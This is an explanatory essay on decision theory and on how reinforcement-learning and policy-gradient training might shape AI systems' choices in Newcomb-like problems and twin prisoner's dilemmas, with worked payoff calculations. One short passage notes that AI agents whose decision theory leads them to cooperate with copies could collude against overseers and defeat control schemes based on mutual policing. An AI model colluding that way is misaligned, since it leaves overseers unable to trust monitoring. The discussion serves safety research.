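# Predicting the decision theory of AI systems from training and competition

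## What does it mean to say that an AI system has a decision theory?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what will follow from its choice. In the main versions, the agent assigns each possible outcome a number, called its utility, multiplies each utility by a probability, adds up the results for each act, and chooses the act with the highest total, called its expected utility. The versions differ over which probabilities to use. The difference has no practical effect on most everyday choices, but it matters when an agent's choice correlates with something valuable that the choice does not cause, such as a prediction somebody has already made about the agent or the choice made by an exact copy of the agent in another room.

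For people, such cases are mostly thought experiments. But an AI system is a program, so its operator can run a thousand copies of it, or test a copy in private before dealing with the original. Researchers have therefore begun to ask which decision theory AI systems will follow, and how much this depends on how developers train them and which systems do well in a market. These questions require knowing what the rival theories are and what it would take for a trained system to have one.

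### Newcomb's problem

The standard test case is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 and named after the physicist William Newcomb. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Earlier, a reliable predictor forecast the agent's choice and put the million in the opaque box only if the forecast was one-boxing. Nothing the agent does now can change the contents.

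| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule of choosing the act on whose performance the expected value is highest, counting what the act indicates as well as what it causes. Write a for an act, o for an outcome and U(o) for the outcome's utility. An agent that follows EDT picks the a with the highest value of

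Σ P(o | a) × U(o),

where P(o | a) is the ordinary conditional probability of o given that the agent does a. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule of choosing the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. The sum looks almost the same:

Σ P(o | do(a)) × U(o).

The notation do(a) comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It stands for setting the act from outside, so that everything the act influences adjusts while everything else stays the same.

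Let c be the predictor's accuracy, the same for people who take one box and people who take two. Under EDT the two options are worth:

- one box: c × 1,000,000
- both boxes: (1 − c) × 1,001,000 + c × 1,000, which simplifies to 1,000 + (1 − c) × 1,000,000

One-boxing is worth more when the predictor's accuracy, c, is above 0.5005 (2,000,000 × c > 1,001,000), which is only slightly better than a coin toss. At 90% accuracy, one box is worth $900,000 and both together are worth $101,000 (Neal 2026, *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*).

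For CDT, let q be the probability that the million is already in the opaque box. CDT treats the choice as an intervention that does not change q, so the expected value of taking one box is q × $1,000,000 and that of taking both is q × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is therefore worth $1,000 more for any q, and the calculation does not use the predictor's accuracy c.

The EDT calculation holds only if c is the agent's own probability, given everything the agent knows. Neal illustrates this with a philosophy student who knows that the predictor asked only about her field of study, and that philosophy students nearly always take both boxes. Before choosing, she can work out that the opaque box is empty. Her choice gives her no further evidence about what is in it, so EDT also tells her to take both boxes.

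One-boxers point out that people who take only one box end up rich. Causal decision theorists answer that the predictor rewards irrationality, and that every one-boxer gives up a free $1,000. Neal, who favours two-boxing when the predictor bases its predictions on statistics about people, observes that fifty-seven years of debate have brought no consensus.

### The twin prisoner's dilemma and functional decision theory

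The philosopher David Lewis pointed out in 1979 that a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of oneself has the same structure. Suppose the two copies cannot communicate, and each gets +1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets +2 and the cooperator gets −1.

An agent that follows CDT gives some probability p to the copy's cooperating and assumes its own choice cannot affect p. Cooperating is worth 2p − 1 and defecting is worth 2p, so defecting is always better by 1. Both copies therefore defect and get 0. Under EDT, cooperating is near-certain evidence that the copy cooperates too, so it is worth about 1, compared with about 0 for defecting. If the copy matches the agent's act only with probability m, cooperating is worth 2m − 1 and defecting 2 − 2m, so EDT favours cooperation only when m is above 0.75, a much higher threshold than in Newcomb's problem.

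*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposed a third rule, which is to choose as if fixing the output of one's decision procedure wherever it runs, including in copies and predictors. Two working calculators given the same sum show the same answer, though neither affects the other. An agent that follows functional decision theory (FDT) regards itself and its copy in the same way, as two runs of one procedure, so it compares only two cases. If the procedure outputs "cooperate", both cooperate and each gets +1. If it outputs "defect", both defect and each gets 0, so the agent cooperates. The formula is CDT's with do(a) replaced by do(the procedure outputs a).

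All three theories agree whenever the act causes every correlation between the act and the rest of the world. EDT and FDT also agree in Newcomb's problem and in the twin prisoner's dilemma, but for different reasons. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, cooperating is evidence that the copy cooperates under EDT, while under FDT it determines what the copy does. EDT and FDT disagree when an act is evidence of something that does not depend on the agent's decision procedure. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) illustrates this with a blackmail case. A homeowner has heard a rumour of termites that would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor sends her a letter demanding $1,000, and sends it only if exactly one of two things is true: there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she will refuse. Once she has the letter, paying is proof that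 there are no termites, so under EDT she pays. Under FDT and CDT she refuses, because her decision does not affect whether there are termites.

FDT's proponents concede that its foundations have a gap. A procedure that outputs "cooperate" could not logically have output "defect" on the same input, yet an agent using FDT must work out what would follow if it had. No general theory of such impossible suppositions exists. The answer seems clear in simple cases like the twins, but the problem would return when a system meets another that is only roughly similar to it.

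### Updatelessness

In a variant of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second box only if it predicts that the agent will leave the $1,000 behind on seeing that box full. If the agent sees the million, it takes both boxes under CDT, because $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000. It does the same under EDT, because it can already see the contents, so its choice is no longer evidence about them.

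Before an agent enters the room, its expected payoff depends on how it would respond to a full box. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, an agent that would take both boxes usually finds the second one empty, and averages 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = $11,000. An agent that would leave the $1,000 averages 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = $990,010, where the last term covers the case in which the predictor errs and the agent takes the $1,000 because the other box is empty. An updateless agent acts on the policy that looked best before it made its present observation, so when it sees a full box, it takes only that box and leaves the $1,000 it can also see.

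Many philosophers find that absurd, including many who one-box in the original problem. Yudkowsky and Soares reply with a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A driver who is very good at spotting lies will rescue a man dying in the desert only if he will pay her $1,000 once they reach the city. Once there, he is safe and gains nothing by paying. Most people feel that he should pay, and the payoffs have the same structure.

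FDT, as its authors present it, is updateless. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, treat updatelessness as a separate ingredient that one can add to CDT or EDT as well, with these results:

| | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | two boxes | two boxes | defect |
| EDT | one box | two boxes | cooperate |
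| Updateless CDT | one box | one box | defect |
| Updateless EDT | one box | one box | cooperate |
| FDT | one box | one box | cooperate |

Updateless CDT one-boxes because an agent's policy, unlike its act, exists early enough to influence the forecast. It still defects against a twin, since one copy's policy does not physically cause the other's. Updateless EDT and FDT match in every column, and MacDermott and colleagues think updateless EDT is probably an adequate stand-in for FDT for analysing machine-learning systems. Updateless EDT is also more practical, because its probabilities can in principle be estimated by watching similar agents, while nobody yet knows how to learn by experiment what FDT requires. A single test reveals little about which theory a system follows, since one that takes one box in Newcomb's problem could belong to any row of the table except CDT's.

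### Why AI systems are likelier to face such choices

People rarely meet exact copies of themselves or near-perfect predictors of their behavior. MacDermott and colleagues expect AI systems to meet both often, because other agents can copy or inspect a system's source code or its weights, the numbers that determine how a neural network responds. A company that runs one model for many customers is already running many copies of it, and two of those copies may negotiate against each other.

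Neal argues that predicting a human choice with near certainty would require measuring a brain in fine detail and simulating its thoughts, which is far beyond present technology and perhaps impossible in principle. Digital computers, however, are built so that their state can be copied exactly. If the program's surroundings are also artificial, with no live video from outside for example, a predictor can run the copy first on a faster machine and see what it chooses. Neal adds that the right decision for an AI in this position may differ from the right one for a person.

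Two copies of an AI system with identical weights can still act differently. They may receive different inputs, and even from the same starting point they can diverge, because language models (systems trained to produce text) usually choose their words partly at random. These differences weaken the correlation between the copies' acts but do not remove it.

An AI system's decision theory matters for safety because several proposals for controlling AI systems rely on agents policing one another, on the expectation that each agent will do best by exposing the others. MacDermott and colleagues point out that agents whose decision theory leads them to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma could collude against their overseers.

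### Acting, reasoning and endorsing

The phrase "this system has decision theory X" can mean that the system acts as X recommends, that it decides by reasoning the way X prescribes, or that it endorses X when asked. Even a person can fit one of these meanings without fitting the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes the view that a rational person who expects to face Newcomb's problem should cultivate a disposition to one-box, even though one-boxing is irrational. Someone who did this would endorse CDT but take one box, perhaps out of trained habit, without calculating.

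Acts are the easiest of these to observe, but an act doesn't show which reasoning produced it. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) represents an agent with one variable for the theory it follows and another for its own model of the situation. The two together determine the act, so different pairs can produce the same act. For example, on Neal's analysis, an agent that follows CDT may one-box if it believes the predictor is simulating it in detail. It can't tell whether it is the original or the simulation, and if it is the simulation, taking one box causes the real box to be full. An observer who saw only the choice might conclude that the agent follows evidential decision theory.

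Even the claim that a system reasons by a decision theory can mean different things. Yudkowsky and Soares note that one can read the EDT formula as a constraint on an agent's probabilities, as advice on how to picture each option, or as a procedure to carry out step by step. A neural network could satisfy the formula in nearly all its choices without computing anything like the sum it contains.

Questionnaires measure which decision theory a model endorses. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) draws on a set of multiple-choice problems, one of which asks what exact copies should do in a prisoner's dilemma. This is an attitude question, meaning that decision theorists disagree on the answer, so a model's choice indicates which theory it favours. A capability question has one agreed answer and tests whether the model understands the subject. Researchers have put both kinds of question to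 many language models, but a model's opinion about copies is not the same as how it acts towards one.

### What training acts on

A policy is the rule, possibly random, that determines what a system does given what it observes. For a language model, the observation is the text so far, and the policy assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, a policy can be as simple as "cooperate with probability p". If two copies follow this policy and choose independently, each earns p on average: p² from joint cooperation, minus p(1 − p) from cooperating alone, plus 2p(1 − p) from defecting alone.

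A reward is a number that scores what the system did. The designers choose how to award it. They might give +1 for winning a game, 1 if a computer program passes its tests and 0 if it fails, or a human rater's score for a helpful answer. In a training version of Newcomb's problem, the reward could be the dollars won. Training uses the reward to adjust the system, which need not want the reward or have any concept of it.

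A gradient update is a small change to the weights that should raise the expected reward. A model has millions or billions of weights, and the gradient is the direction of change across all of them that raises the estimated reward fastest. The training program moves the weights a short step in that direction: new weights = old weights + step size × gradient. Each step changes behaviour very little, and training consists of many steps.

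Reinforcement learning connects these parts in a loop. The system acts, the environment returns a reward, and an algorithm changes the policy so that acts that led to more reward become more frequent. Value-based methods keep a running estimate of the reward from each act and favour the act with the highest estimate. When these methods converge, the policy is typically ratifiable, meaning that it picks only acts that are best given that the environment has already responded to that policy. Policy-gradient methods use gradient updates to adjust the policy's weights directly. Before reinforcement learning, developers of language models usually train the model to predict a large body of human writing, which includes arguments about Newcomb's problem.

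Reward in this loop ordinarily depends on what the system does. Suppose one system works through the EDT calculation and cooperates with its copy, while another has only learned to cooperate with whatever resembles it. Both earn +1, so the reward doesn't favour either system, and an observer who knows only that training favoured cooperation has to infer how the system decides. Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, which helps because observers can inspect that text. But training can also shape the text, and it may not match the computation that produced the act.

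A model's stated views on decision theory may not match how it acts, because the two can be trained in different settings. Its answers to questions about decision theory are often rewarded by human raters who like clear, balanced explanations. A model could learn from those raters to explain why cooperating with a copy of itself is wise, and also learn to defect against every copy it meets in a simulated market that rewards each deal by its own profit.

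## Which decision theory follows from repeating what has paid off?

The simplest way to learn from reward is to repeat whatever has been rewarded, a rule psychologists call the law of effect. A learner that follows it records what it did and what reward followed, then in a similar situation picks the act with the highest average reward. The rule contains no theory of choice, but the learner's choices can still match one decision theory better than another. In a Newcomb-like problem, where an act correlates with something valuable that it does not cause, which theory they match depends on what the predictor can foresee and on how the learner got its records.

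### The average of past rewards

Oesterheld (2018), in *Doing what has worked well in the past*, showed that repeating what has paid off leads to EDT. Suppose a learner has faced the same problem many times and took act a in n of those rounds. Its average reward for a is the sum, over all outcomes o, of the reward for o multiplied by the share of the n rounds in which o occurred. As n grows, that share approaches P(o | a), so if reward measures utility, the average approaches the expected value that EDT assigns to a. The learner never considers whether a caused o. The proof assumes that the rounds are alike and that the learner has tried every act many times.

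Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem foresees the act itself and is right 90% of the time. A learner takes both boxes in 950 of 1,000 rounds and only the opaque box in the other 50, which are chosen at random. The predictor wrongly fills the opaque box in about 95 of the two-boxing rounds, so two-boxing averages $101,000. The box is full in about 45 of the one-boxing rounds, so one-boxing averages $900,000, and the learner switches to it.

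A causal decision theorist would object that the learner could have had $1,000 more in each of those 50 rounds by taking both boxes. The learner's records can't confirm or refute this, because they show the result of only one act per round. Oesterheld starts from this point. If nobody can test claims about what would have happened, perhaps nobody can test decision theories either, but a learner can still apply the law of effect.

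Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen (2016) simulated such a learner in *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*. In their story, two underwater robots that cannot communicate must each decide whether to repair a leaking oil well. A robot that repairs the well loses 2,000 if the other also repairs it and 4,000 if the other does not. A robot that leaves the leak loses 1,000 if the other repairs it and 3,000 if neither does. These are the payoffs of the twin prisoner's dilemma in thousands, with 3,000 subtracted from each. The Newcomb version replaces the other robot with a forecast that matches the robot's own choice with a fixed probability.

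The learner in the simulation took the act it estimated to be best 90% of the time and otherwise explored at random, for 10,000 rounds in each of 50 runs. It learned to repair when the forecast's accuracy was well above 0.75 and not to repair when it was well below. At about 0.75 it chose at random. EDT gives the same threshold for the twins. Meyer and colleagues also ran an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, in which the other robot's choice did not depend on the learner's. There the learner repaired the leak only when the reward was the sum of both robots' payoffs.

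One-boxing is compatible with both EDT and FDT, but in two other problems the rule follows EDT rather than FDT. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the learner can average its payoffs separately for rounds where it sees a full box and rounds where it sees an empty one. When the box is full, taking both boxes has always paid $1,000 more, so the learner comes to take both. An accurate predictor then rarely fills the box, and the learner earns far less than an updateless agent would.

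The other problem is the termite letter, in which paying $1,000 proves there are no termites but does not prevent them. In past rounds with a letter, the learner lost $1,000 when it paid and $1,000,000 when it refused, so it learns to pay. If termites strike in 10% of rounds, a learner that always pays receives the letter in the other 90%. It therefore pays $900 a round on average, while its chance of termites stays the same.

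### Newcomb's problem, repeated

Vanessa Kosoy, who researches the mathematics of learning agents, made a broader claim in a comment on Finnveden's *Formalising decision theory is hard* (2019). She argued that any reinforcement learning algorithm that plays Newcomb's problem repeatedly will learn to one-box, because one-boxing gets it the money. She adds that reinforcement learning looks like CDT at first sight, because the learner's model treats its actions as having no causes. But the learner gets this model from experience, in which money appears whenever it takes one box. It therefore comes to treat one-boxing as the cause of the money and chooses as CDT would recommend if that were true. Finnveden agrees about the outcome and thinks that reinforcement learning without an explicit model of the world learns the EDT policy in most or all situations.

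Repetition can change the problem, though. Neal stipulates that only a single episode matters in the standard problem, so nobody has a reason to one-box now to influence a later forecast. Suppose instead that the predictor fills the box if the agent one-boxed in the previous round. Two-boxing then gains $1,000 now and costs $1,000,000 in the next round. An agent that values a dollar in the next round at more than a tenth of a cent today will therefore one-box whether it follows CDT or EDT.

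Abram Demski, another researcher on the theory of agents, asked Kosoy what happens when an agent cares very little about later rounds or is playing the last one. Kosoy answered that an agent that prefers a small gain now to a larger one later should two-box. Demski replied that impatience doesn't explain the loss, because if the predictor can study the agent before the first round, an agent that would predictably one-box does better even in that round. Kosoy then asked how the agent could know that the predictor would be right the first time. Kosoy argued that the agent would have to learn this, perhaps from a series of other predictors, and would then also learn that one-boxing earns more money.

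Kosoy also limited her claim. She expected the learner to two-box if the predictor only analyses the agent's source code and ignores what the agent actually chooses. The predictor can forecast each act perfectly only if the agent's choices are not random or the predictor can see the random numbers behind them. She thought the agent would find it harder to learn about a predictor that responds to the agent's probabilities, because the agent can't easily discover such a response by experiment.

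### When the environment responds to the policy

Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, studied predictors of this kind and found that learning often leads to two-boxing. In their opening example, the developers of a self-driving car try careful and aggressive driving on randomly chosen days, while other drivers don't know which style the car is using. Careful driving may do well in this trial. Once careful self-driving cars are common and drivers know that they rarely take risks, people cut in front of them more often, and careful driving becomes slower than it was in the trial.

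Bell and colleagues call such an environment a Newcomblike decision process. It is a variant of the Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, which consists of a set of states, a set of acts, rules for the next state and the reward, and a discount factor that scales down later rewards. In the standard model, the next state and the reward depend on the current state and the act, but in a Newcomblike decision process they can also depend directly on the policy's probabilities of choosing each act. Other agents need not respond rationally to the policy, so the model also covers drivers who misjudge a car.

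A value-based learner keeps one running estimate, called a Q-value, for each act in each state. When there is only one state and later rounds don't matter, the usual update is

new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward − old estimate),

where α is a step size between 0 and 1. If the estimate for one-boxing is $900,000 and α is 0.1, one empty box lowers it to $810,000.

The learner also needs a rule for choosing an act. An ε-greedy learner takes the act with the highest estimate, but with a small probability ε it tries something else. A softmax learner takes each act with a probability proportional to exp(estimate / temperature). At a high temperature it chooses almost at random, and as the temperature falls it concentrates on the act with the highest estimate.

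The main theorem concerns learners whose reward estimates become accurate if their policy settles, and which eventually take only the acts with the highest estimated reward. If such a learner converges to a policy, that policy must be ratifiable. This is because once the policy settles, so does the environment's response to it, and the estimates approach the true reward of each act under that response. If the policy still used an act that was worse than another, the estimates would come to reflect the difference and the learner would change its policy. Common methods such as Q-learning and SARSA meet the accuracy condition if they keep exploring and use suitable step sizes, and if the environment's response changes smoothly with the policy. Such environments always have a ratifiable policy.

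A ratifiable policy can be much worse than the ex ante optimal policy, which has the highest expected reward after accounting for how predictors and copies respond to it. In Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box is worth 5 and the opaque box is worth 10 when full. The predictor fills the opaque box with a probability equal to the policy's probability of one-boxing. Always one-boxing is ex ante optimal and earns 10 a round. It is not ratifiable, because taking both boxes would earn 15 when the opaque box is certain to be full. The only ratifiable policy is to always two-box, which earns 5.

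The same holds for the twin prisoner's dilemma when each copy draws its choice independently from the same policy. Defecting earns 1 more than cooperating no matter how often the policy cooperates, so always defecting is the only ratifiable policy, even though always cooperating would earn each copy 1 instead of 0. Bell and colleagues show that in any symmetric game against an opponent with the same policy, a policy is ratifiable exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium for both sides to play it, meaning that neither side can gain by changing only its own choice.

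### Predicting the act or predicting the policy

Kosoy's claim and the theorem are compatible because they describe different predictors. If the predictor foresees the learner's actual choices, including random ones, then the box is usually full when the learner one-boxes at random and empty when it two-boxes at random. The learner therefore discovers through exploration that one-boxing earns more, as in the example with 1,000 rounds.

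Now suppose the predictor knows the policy's probabilities but can't foresee the random draw. A policy that one-boxes 95% of the time finds the opaque box full in 95% of rounds, whichever act it happens to draw. Two-boxing therefore earns exactly $1,000 more on average. With the usual amounts in the boxes, the averages are:

| Policy's probability of one-boxing | Average when it one-boxes | Average when it two-boxes | Average over all rounds |
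|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 (if it ever did) | $1,000,000 |
| 95% | $950,000 | $951,000 | $950,050 |
| 50% | $500,000 | $501,000 | $500,500 |
| 5% | $50,000 | $51,000 | $50,950 |
| 0% | $0 (if it ever did) | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Two-boxing has the better average at every level. A learner that follows that difference in small steps moves down the table, and its earnings fall by about $900,000 a round between the second row and the fourth. Its estimates for one-boxing and two-boxing fall together, so comparing them does not show that the learner's own change of policy emptied the box.

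This is consistent with Oesterheld's result. The learner still chooses the act with the best conditional average, as EDT prescribes, but once the policy is fixed, the act gives no further information about the box. The same is true for Neal's philosophy student, who can work out the forecast before she chooses. Under a fixed policy, the conditional average equals the causal one, so a learner that compares acts behaves as both CDT and EDT recommend to an agent that knows its own policy.

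The outcome would be different if the learner compared whole policies. Suppose it one-boxed for 1,000 rounds and then two-boxed for 1,000 rounds. It would earn about $1,000,000 a round in the first block and $1,000 a round in the second, so it would keep one-boxing. Bell and colleagues note that earlier work on learning in Newcomb-like problems, including Oesterheld's, mostly had the learner assign values directly to policies, or more generally to whatever it chooses. Their own learner chooses a policy but assigns values to single acts. They mention that learning to predict reward as a function of the policy might avoid the problem, but they leave open how practical this is. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built an infra-Bayesian learner, which plans for the worst case among the models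 it considers possible. It also compares policies, and it one-boxes.

It is debatable which predictor is more realistic for AI systems. Bell and colleagues favour the one that knows the policy, since an AI system can at least act pseudo-randomly, while anyone with its source code can work out the probabilities. A predictor could also estimate the probabilities by running a copy of the system many times and counting how often it chooses each act. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) gives an example of a predictor that forecasts an act with a probability equal to the fourth power of the policy's probability for it, as if it drew four samples and needed all four to agree. In Newcomb's problem, such a predictor would fill the box in 81% of rounds for a policy that one-boxes 95% of the time. But two-boxing in any given round would still earn $1,000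 more than one-boxing, because the samples are separate from the real draw.

Pseudo-random numbers, however, come from a fixed calculation that starts from a number called the seed. A predictor that has the program and the seed, and can reproduce the inputs, could compute the system's exact choice. A learner facing this predictor would find that one-boxing earns more. So the same AI system could learn to one-box or to two-box, depending on whether the predictor has the seed.

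### The effect of exploration

Exploration leads a learner to one-box when the predictor foresees its acts, but undermines one-boxing when the predictor knows only its policy. A learner that settled on one-boxing early and stopped exploring could keep one-boxing against either predictor. It would keep getting the million and, against the second predictor, would never find the extra $1,000 from two-boxing. Bell and colleagues prove that without continued exploration a policy must still meet a weaker condition, that all the acts it uses earn the same. Any policy that always takes the same act meets this condition, including always one-boxing.

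The theorem also applies only if the policy converges, which it may not. In Bell and colleagues' version of the problem, suppose an ε-greedy learner currently favours one-boxing and estimates that it earns about 10. When the learner occasionally two-boxes at random, the box is full and it earns about 15, which raises its estimate for two-boxing. Once that estimate passes 10, the learner switches to two-boxing, the predictor reads the new policy and leaves the box empty, and the next two-boxing round earns about 5. The estimate drops below 10 again and the learner returns to one-boxing. About half of its two-boxing rounds earn 15 and half earn 5, so the two estimates stay close together. As exploration becomes rarer, the learner one-boxes in nearly every round, but its policy keeps flipping and never converges.

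If the same learner had started with a low estimate for one-boxing, it would keep two-boxing, because each time it one-boxed at random it would find the box empty and its estimate would stay low. The conditions that Bell and colleagues derive for long-run frequencies allow either outcome. A softmax learner with small updates is less likely to keep one-boxing, because it passes gradually through the mixed policies in the table. So a learner's starting estimates and how it explores can matter as much as the payoffs.

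A learner's starting point also matters in problems without a dilemma. Suppose a learner plays against an opponent that draws from the same policy, and both get 2 if they both choose a, 1 if they both choose b, and nothing otherwise. If the policy chooses a with probability x, then a earns 2x on average and b earns 1 − x, so a earns more only when x is above 1/3. A learner that starts at 0.3 drifts towards always choosing b, which earns 1 per round, although always choosing a would earn 2. Always choosing b is ratifiable, because choosing a against an opponent that is sure to choose b earns nothing.

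### Learners that never settle

In some problems, any predictable choice turns out badly. In Death in Damascus, which the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper described in 1976, a man must choose between staying in Damascus and fleeing to Aleppo. Death has already gone to the city where he predicts the man will be. In Bell and colleagues' version, surviving is worth 10 and dying 0, and Death goes to each city with the probability that the man's policy assigns to it.

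If the policy chooses Damascus 90% of the time, staying earns 1 on average and fleeing earns 9. The learner therefore shifts towards Aleppo, but once it favours Aleppo, Damascus earns more. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time, which is also the ex ante optimal policy and earns 5 on average. An ε-greedy learner can't settle there, because it always favours one city. With ε at 0.1, it keeps switching between choosing Damascus 90% of the time and choosing Aleppo 90% of the time, and either policy earns 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.8 on average. Over many rounds it may visit both cities equally often, as the optimal policy does, but it earns little more than a third as much because Death can predict which city it currently favours.

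If Death instead foresaw the man's actual choice with 90% accuracy, the man would earn 1 on average in either city, however he decided, including at random. A learner's estimates would therefore give it no reason to prefer either city.

A softmax learner can converge to a mixture if its temperature falls slowly enough. Bell and colleagues tested this on a variant in which dying in Aleppo is worth 5, so always fleeing there earns 5. If the policy chooses Aleppo with probability x, Aleppo earns 10 − 5x and Damascus earns 10x. Both earn about 6.7 at x = 2/3, and this mixture is again both ratifiable and optimal. The team ran the learner at least 20,000 times for each of many cooling speeds, and counted a run as a success if its estimate of Aleppo's value was at least 5.5 after 5,000 rounds. Slow cooling reliably led to the mixture, and fewer runs reached it with faster cooling.

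Slow cooling is not always enough for a learner to converge. Bell and colleagues use a game of rock-paper-scissors in which the opponent's move is sampled from the learner's own policy, and a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. Always playing rock earns 0, but it isn't ratifiable, because paper would beat the opponent's rock. Mixing all three equally is ratifiable and earns −3 on average. In simulations, ε-greedy learners moved from one act to another in ever longer cycles, and softmax learners did not appear to converge either. Bell and colleagues conjecture that neither can settle in this game, but have not proved it. They do have a proof for a more artificial three-act problem, where equal mixing is the only ratifiable policy but a softmax learner close to it tends to move away.

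### The smoking lesion

The correlation in Newcomb's problem comes from a predictor, but many everyday correlations come from a common cause. *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)* discusses the best-known example, the smoking lesion. A lesion causes both the desire to smoke and lung cancer, so smoking and cancer are strongly correlated even though smoking does not cause cancer. CDT therefore recommends smoking to someone who enjoys it, while EDT seems to recommend abstaining, since smoking is evidence of the lesion. *Egan and Agents* describes a similar case, in which an oncoming migraine causes a craving for chocolate, and notes that such cases are usually taken to favour CDT over EDT.

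Suppose 200 people in a group of 1,000 have the lesion. If the choice is theirs, 90% of these people smoke, as do 10% of the other 800. Whether they smoke or not, 80% of those with the lesion get cancer, as do 5% of the others. Smoking adds 1 to a person's payoff and cancer subtracts 10. The table compares this group with one in which a coin toss decides who smokes.

| | Cancer among smokers | Cancer among non-smokers | Average value of smoking | Average value of abstaining |
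|---|---|---|---|---|
| People choose for themselves | 57% | 7% | −4.7 | −0.7 |
| A coin toss decides | 20% | 20% | −1 | −2 |

The lesion affects what people want to do but not how a coin lands, so it is as common among people who smoke because of the coin as among those who abstain because of it. The correlation disappears, and smoking comes out ahead by 1, which is what it is worth. A learner that explores at random and compares those trials finds the right answer, and EDT and CDT agree on it.

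A predictor that foresees acts can also foresee the coin toss. In Newcomb's problem, unlike in the smoking case, the correlation therefore survives random exploration, and the learner keeps one-boxing. Repeating what has paid off thus leads to the answer most people find intuitive in the smoking case and to EDT's answer in Newcomb's problem.

Exploration has this effect only in the rounds that the random draw decides. If the coin decides for 10% of people and the rest follow their desires, a learner that averages over everybody still finds cancer in about 50% of smokers and 8% of non-smokers, and concludes that smoking is harmful. To avoid this error, it would have to average over only the people for whom the coin decided.

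A learner that observes others but never experiments has only the first line of the table. More data of the same kind will not help, because the two averages will settle at −4.7 and −0.7. The learner can reach the right answer if the records show who had the lesion. The cancer rate is 80% for both smokers and non-smokers among the 200 people with the lesion, and 5% for both among the other 800. Smoking is therefore better by 1 in each group. Without that information, repeating what has gone well for others leads the learner to abstain.

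*Are causal decision theorists trying to outsmart conditional probabilities?* suggests that the intuition in favour of smoking may often come from a belief that the stated probabilities are wrong and that nobody should bet on them. The coin toss supports this for anyone whose choice the lesion does not influence, because the 57% figure describes people who followed their desires. But if the lesion influences how a person deliberates, the figure may apply to that person, and then EDT and CDT really disagree.

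## Does policy-gradient training improve the single act or the whole policy?

Policy-gradient methods adjust a policy's weights directly, without first estimating what each act earns. After each round, the training program raises the probability of the act that the system took, and raises it more if the reward was larger:

new weights = old weights + step size × reward × ∇ log π(act).

Here π(act) is the probability that the policy gave to the act, and ∇ log π(act) is the direction that raises the logarithm of that probability fastest. A policy rarely takes its unlikely acts, so they get few updates, and the logarithm compensates by making each of those updates proportionally larger. Developers usually also subtract a baseline from the reward, such as the average reward so far, so that an act becomes more frequent only if it earned more than usual. This makes the updates less noisy and ordinarily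 leaves their average direction unchanged.

If the weights affect the reward only through the system's own act, the average policy-gradient update points in the direction in which expected reward rises fastest. In a Newcomb-like problem, the weights also affect a predictor's forecast or a copy's choice. Own-action credit ignores this effect, because it adjusts each decision by the reward that decision earned and holds copies and predictors fixed. Shared credit also counts how the same change in weights affects copies and predictors.

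### Two slopes in the twin prisoner's dilemma

Suppose a system cooperates with probability p and its copy with probability q. The system's expected reward is pq (both cooperate), plus 2(1 − p)q (only the copy does), minus p(1 − q) (only the system does). This simplifies to

2q − p.

If q stays fixed, the reward falls by 1 for each unit increase in p, so own-action credit teaches the system to defect. But the copy has the same weights. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL*, which reports an experiment on the language model Kimi K2.6, points out that copies with the same weights and prompt have effectively the same probability of cooperating. Setting q = p makes the reward equal to p, so shared credit teaches cooperation.

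The table compares the two kinds of credit on the same rounds when p and q are both 0.5. ∇ log π is then +2 for cooperating and −2 for defecting, and each outcome occurs in a quarter of rounds. Own-action credit multiplies the system's reward by ∇ log π for its own act, while shared credit multiplies it by the sum of ∇ log π for both acts.

| Outcome | System's reward | Own-action credit | Shared credit |
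|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | +1 | +2 | +4 |
| Only the system cooperates | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| Only the copy cooperates | +2 | −4 | 0 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | +0.5 | −1 | +1 |

Half of the difference comes from the rounds in which the system defects alone and earns 2. Under own-action credit, that reward makes defection more frequent. Under shared credit, it reinforces the system's defection and the copy's cooperation equally, and the two effects cancel because both acts come from the same weights.

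The gain expected under own-action credit is therefore wrong. Lowering p from 0.5 to 0.4 would gain the system 0.1 if the copy stayed at 0.5, but the copy also moves to 0.4, so each earns 0.4 instead of 0.5. Further updates take both down to 0, which is the only ratifiable policy in this game. A developer who trains a model against a copy and treats the copy as part of the environment gets own-action credit by default.

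The other player may be only partly similar, for example a model with related weights. If its probability of cooperating rises by s for each unit of p, the full slope is 2s − 1, so training with shared credit increases cooperation only when s is above 1/2. EDT has the same threshold. It favours cooperation when the other player matches the system's act with a probability above 0.75, and a match probability of m corresponds to s = 2m − 1, so 0.75 gives s = 1/2.

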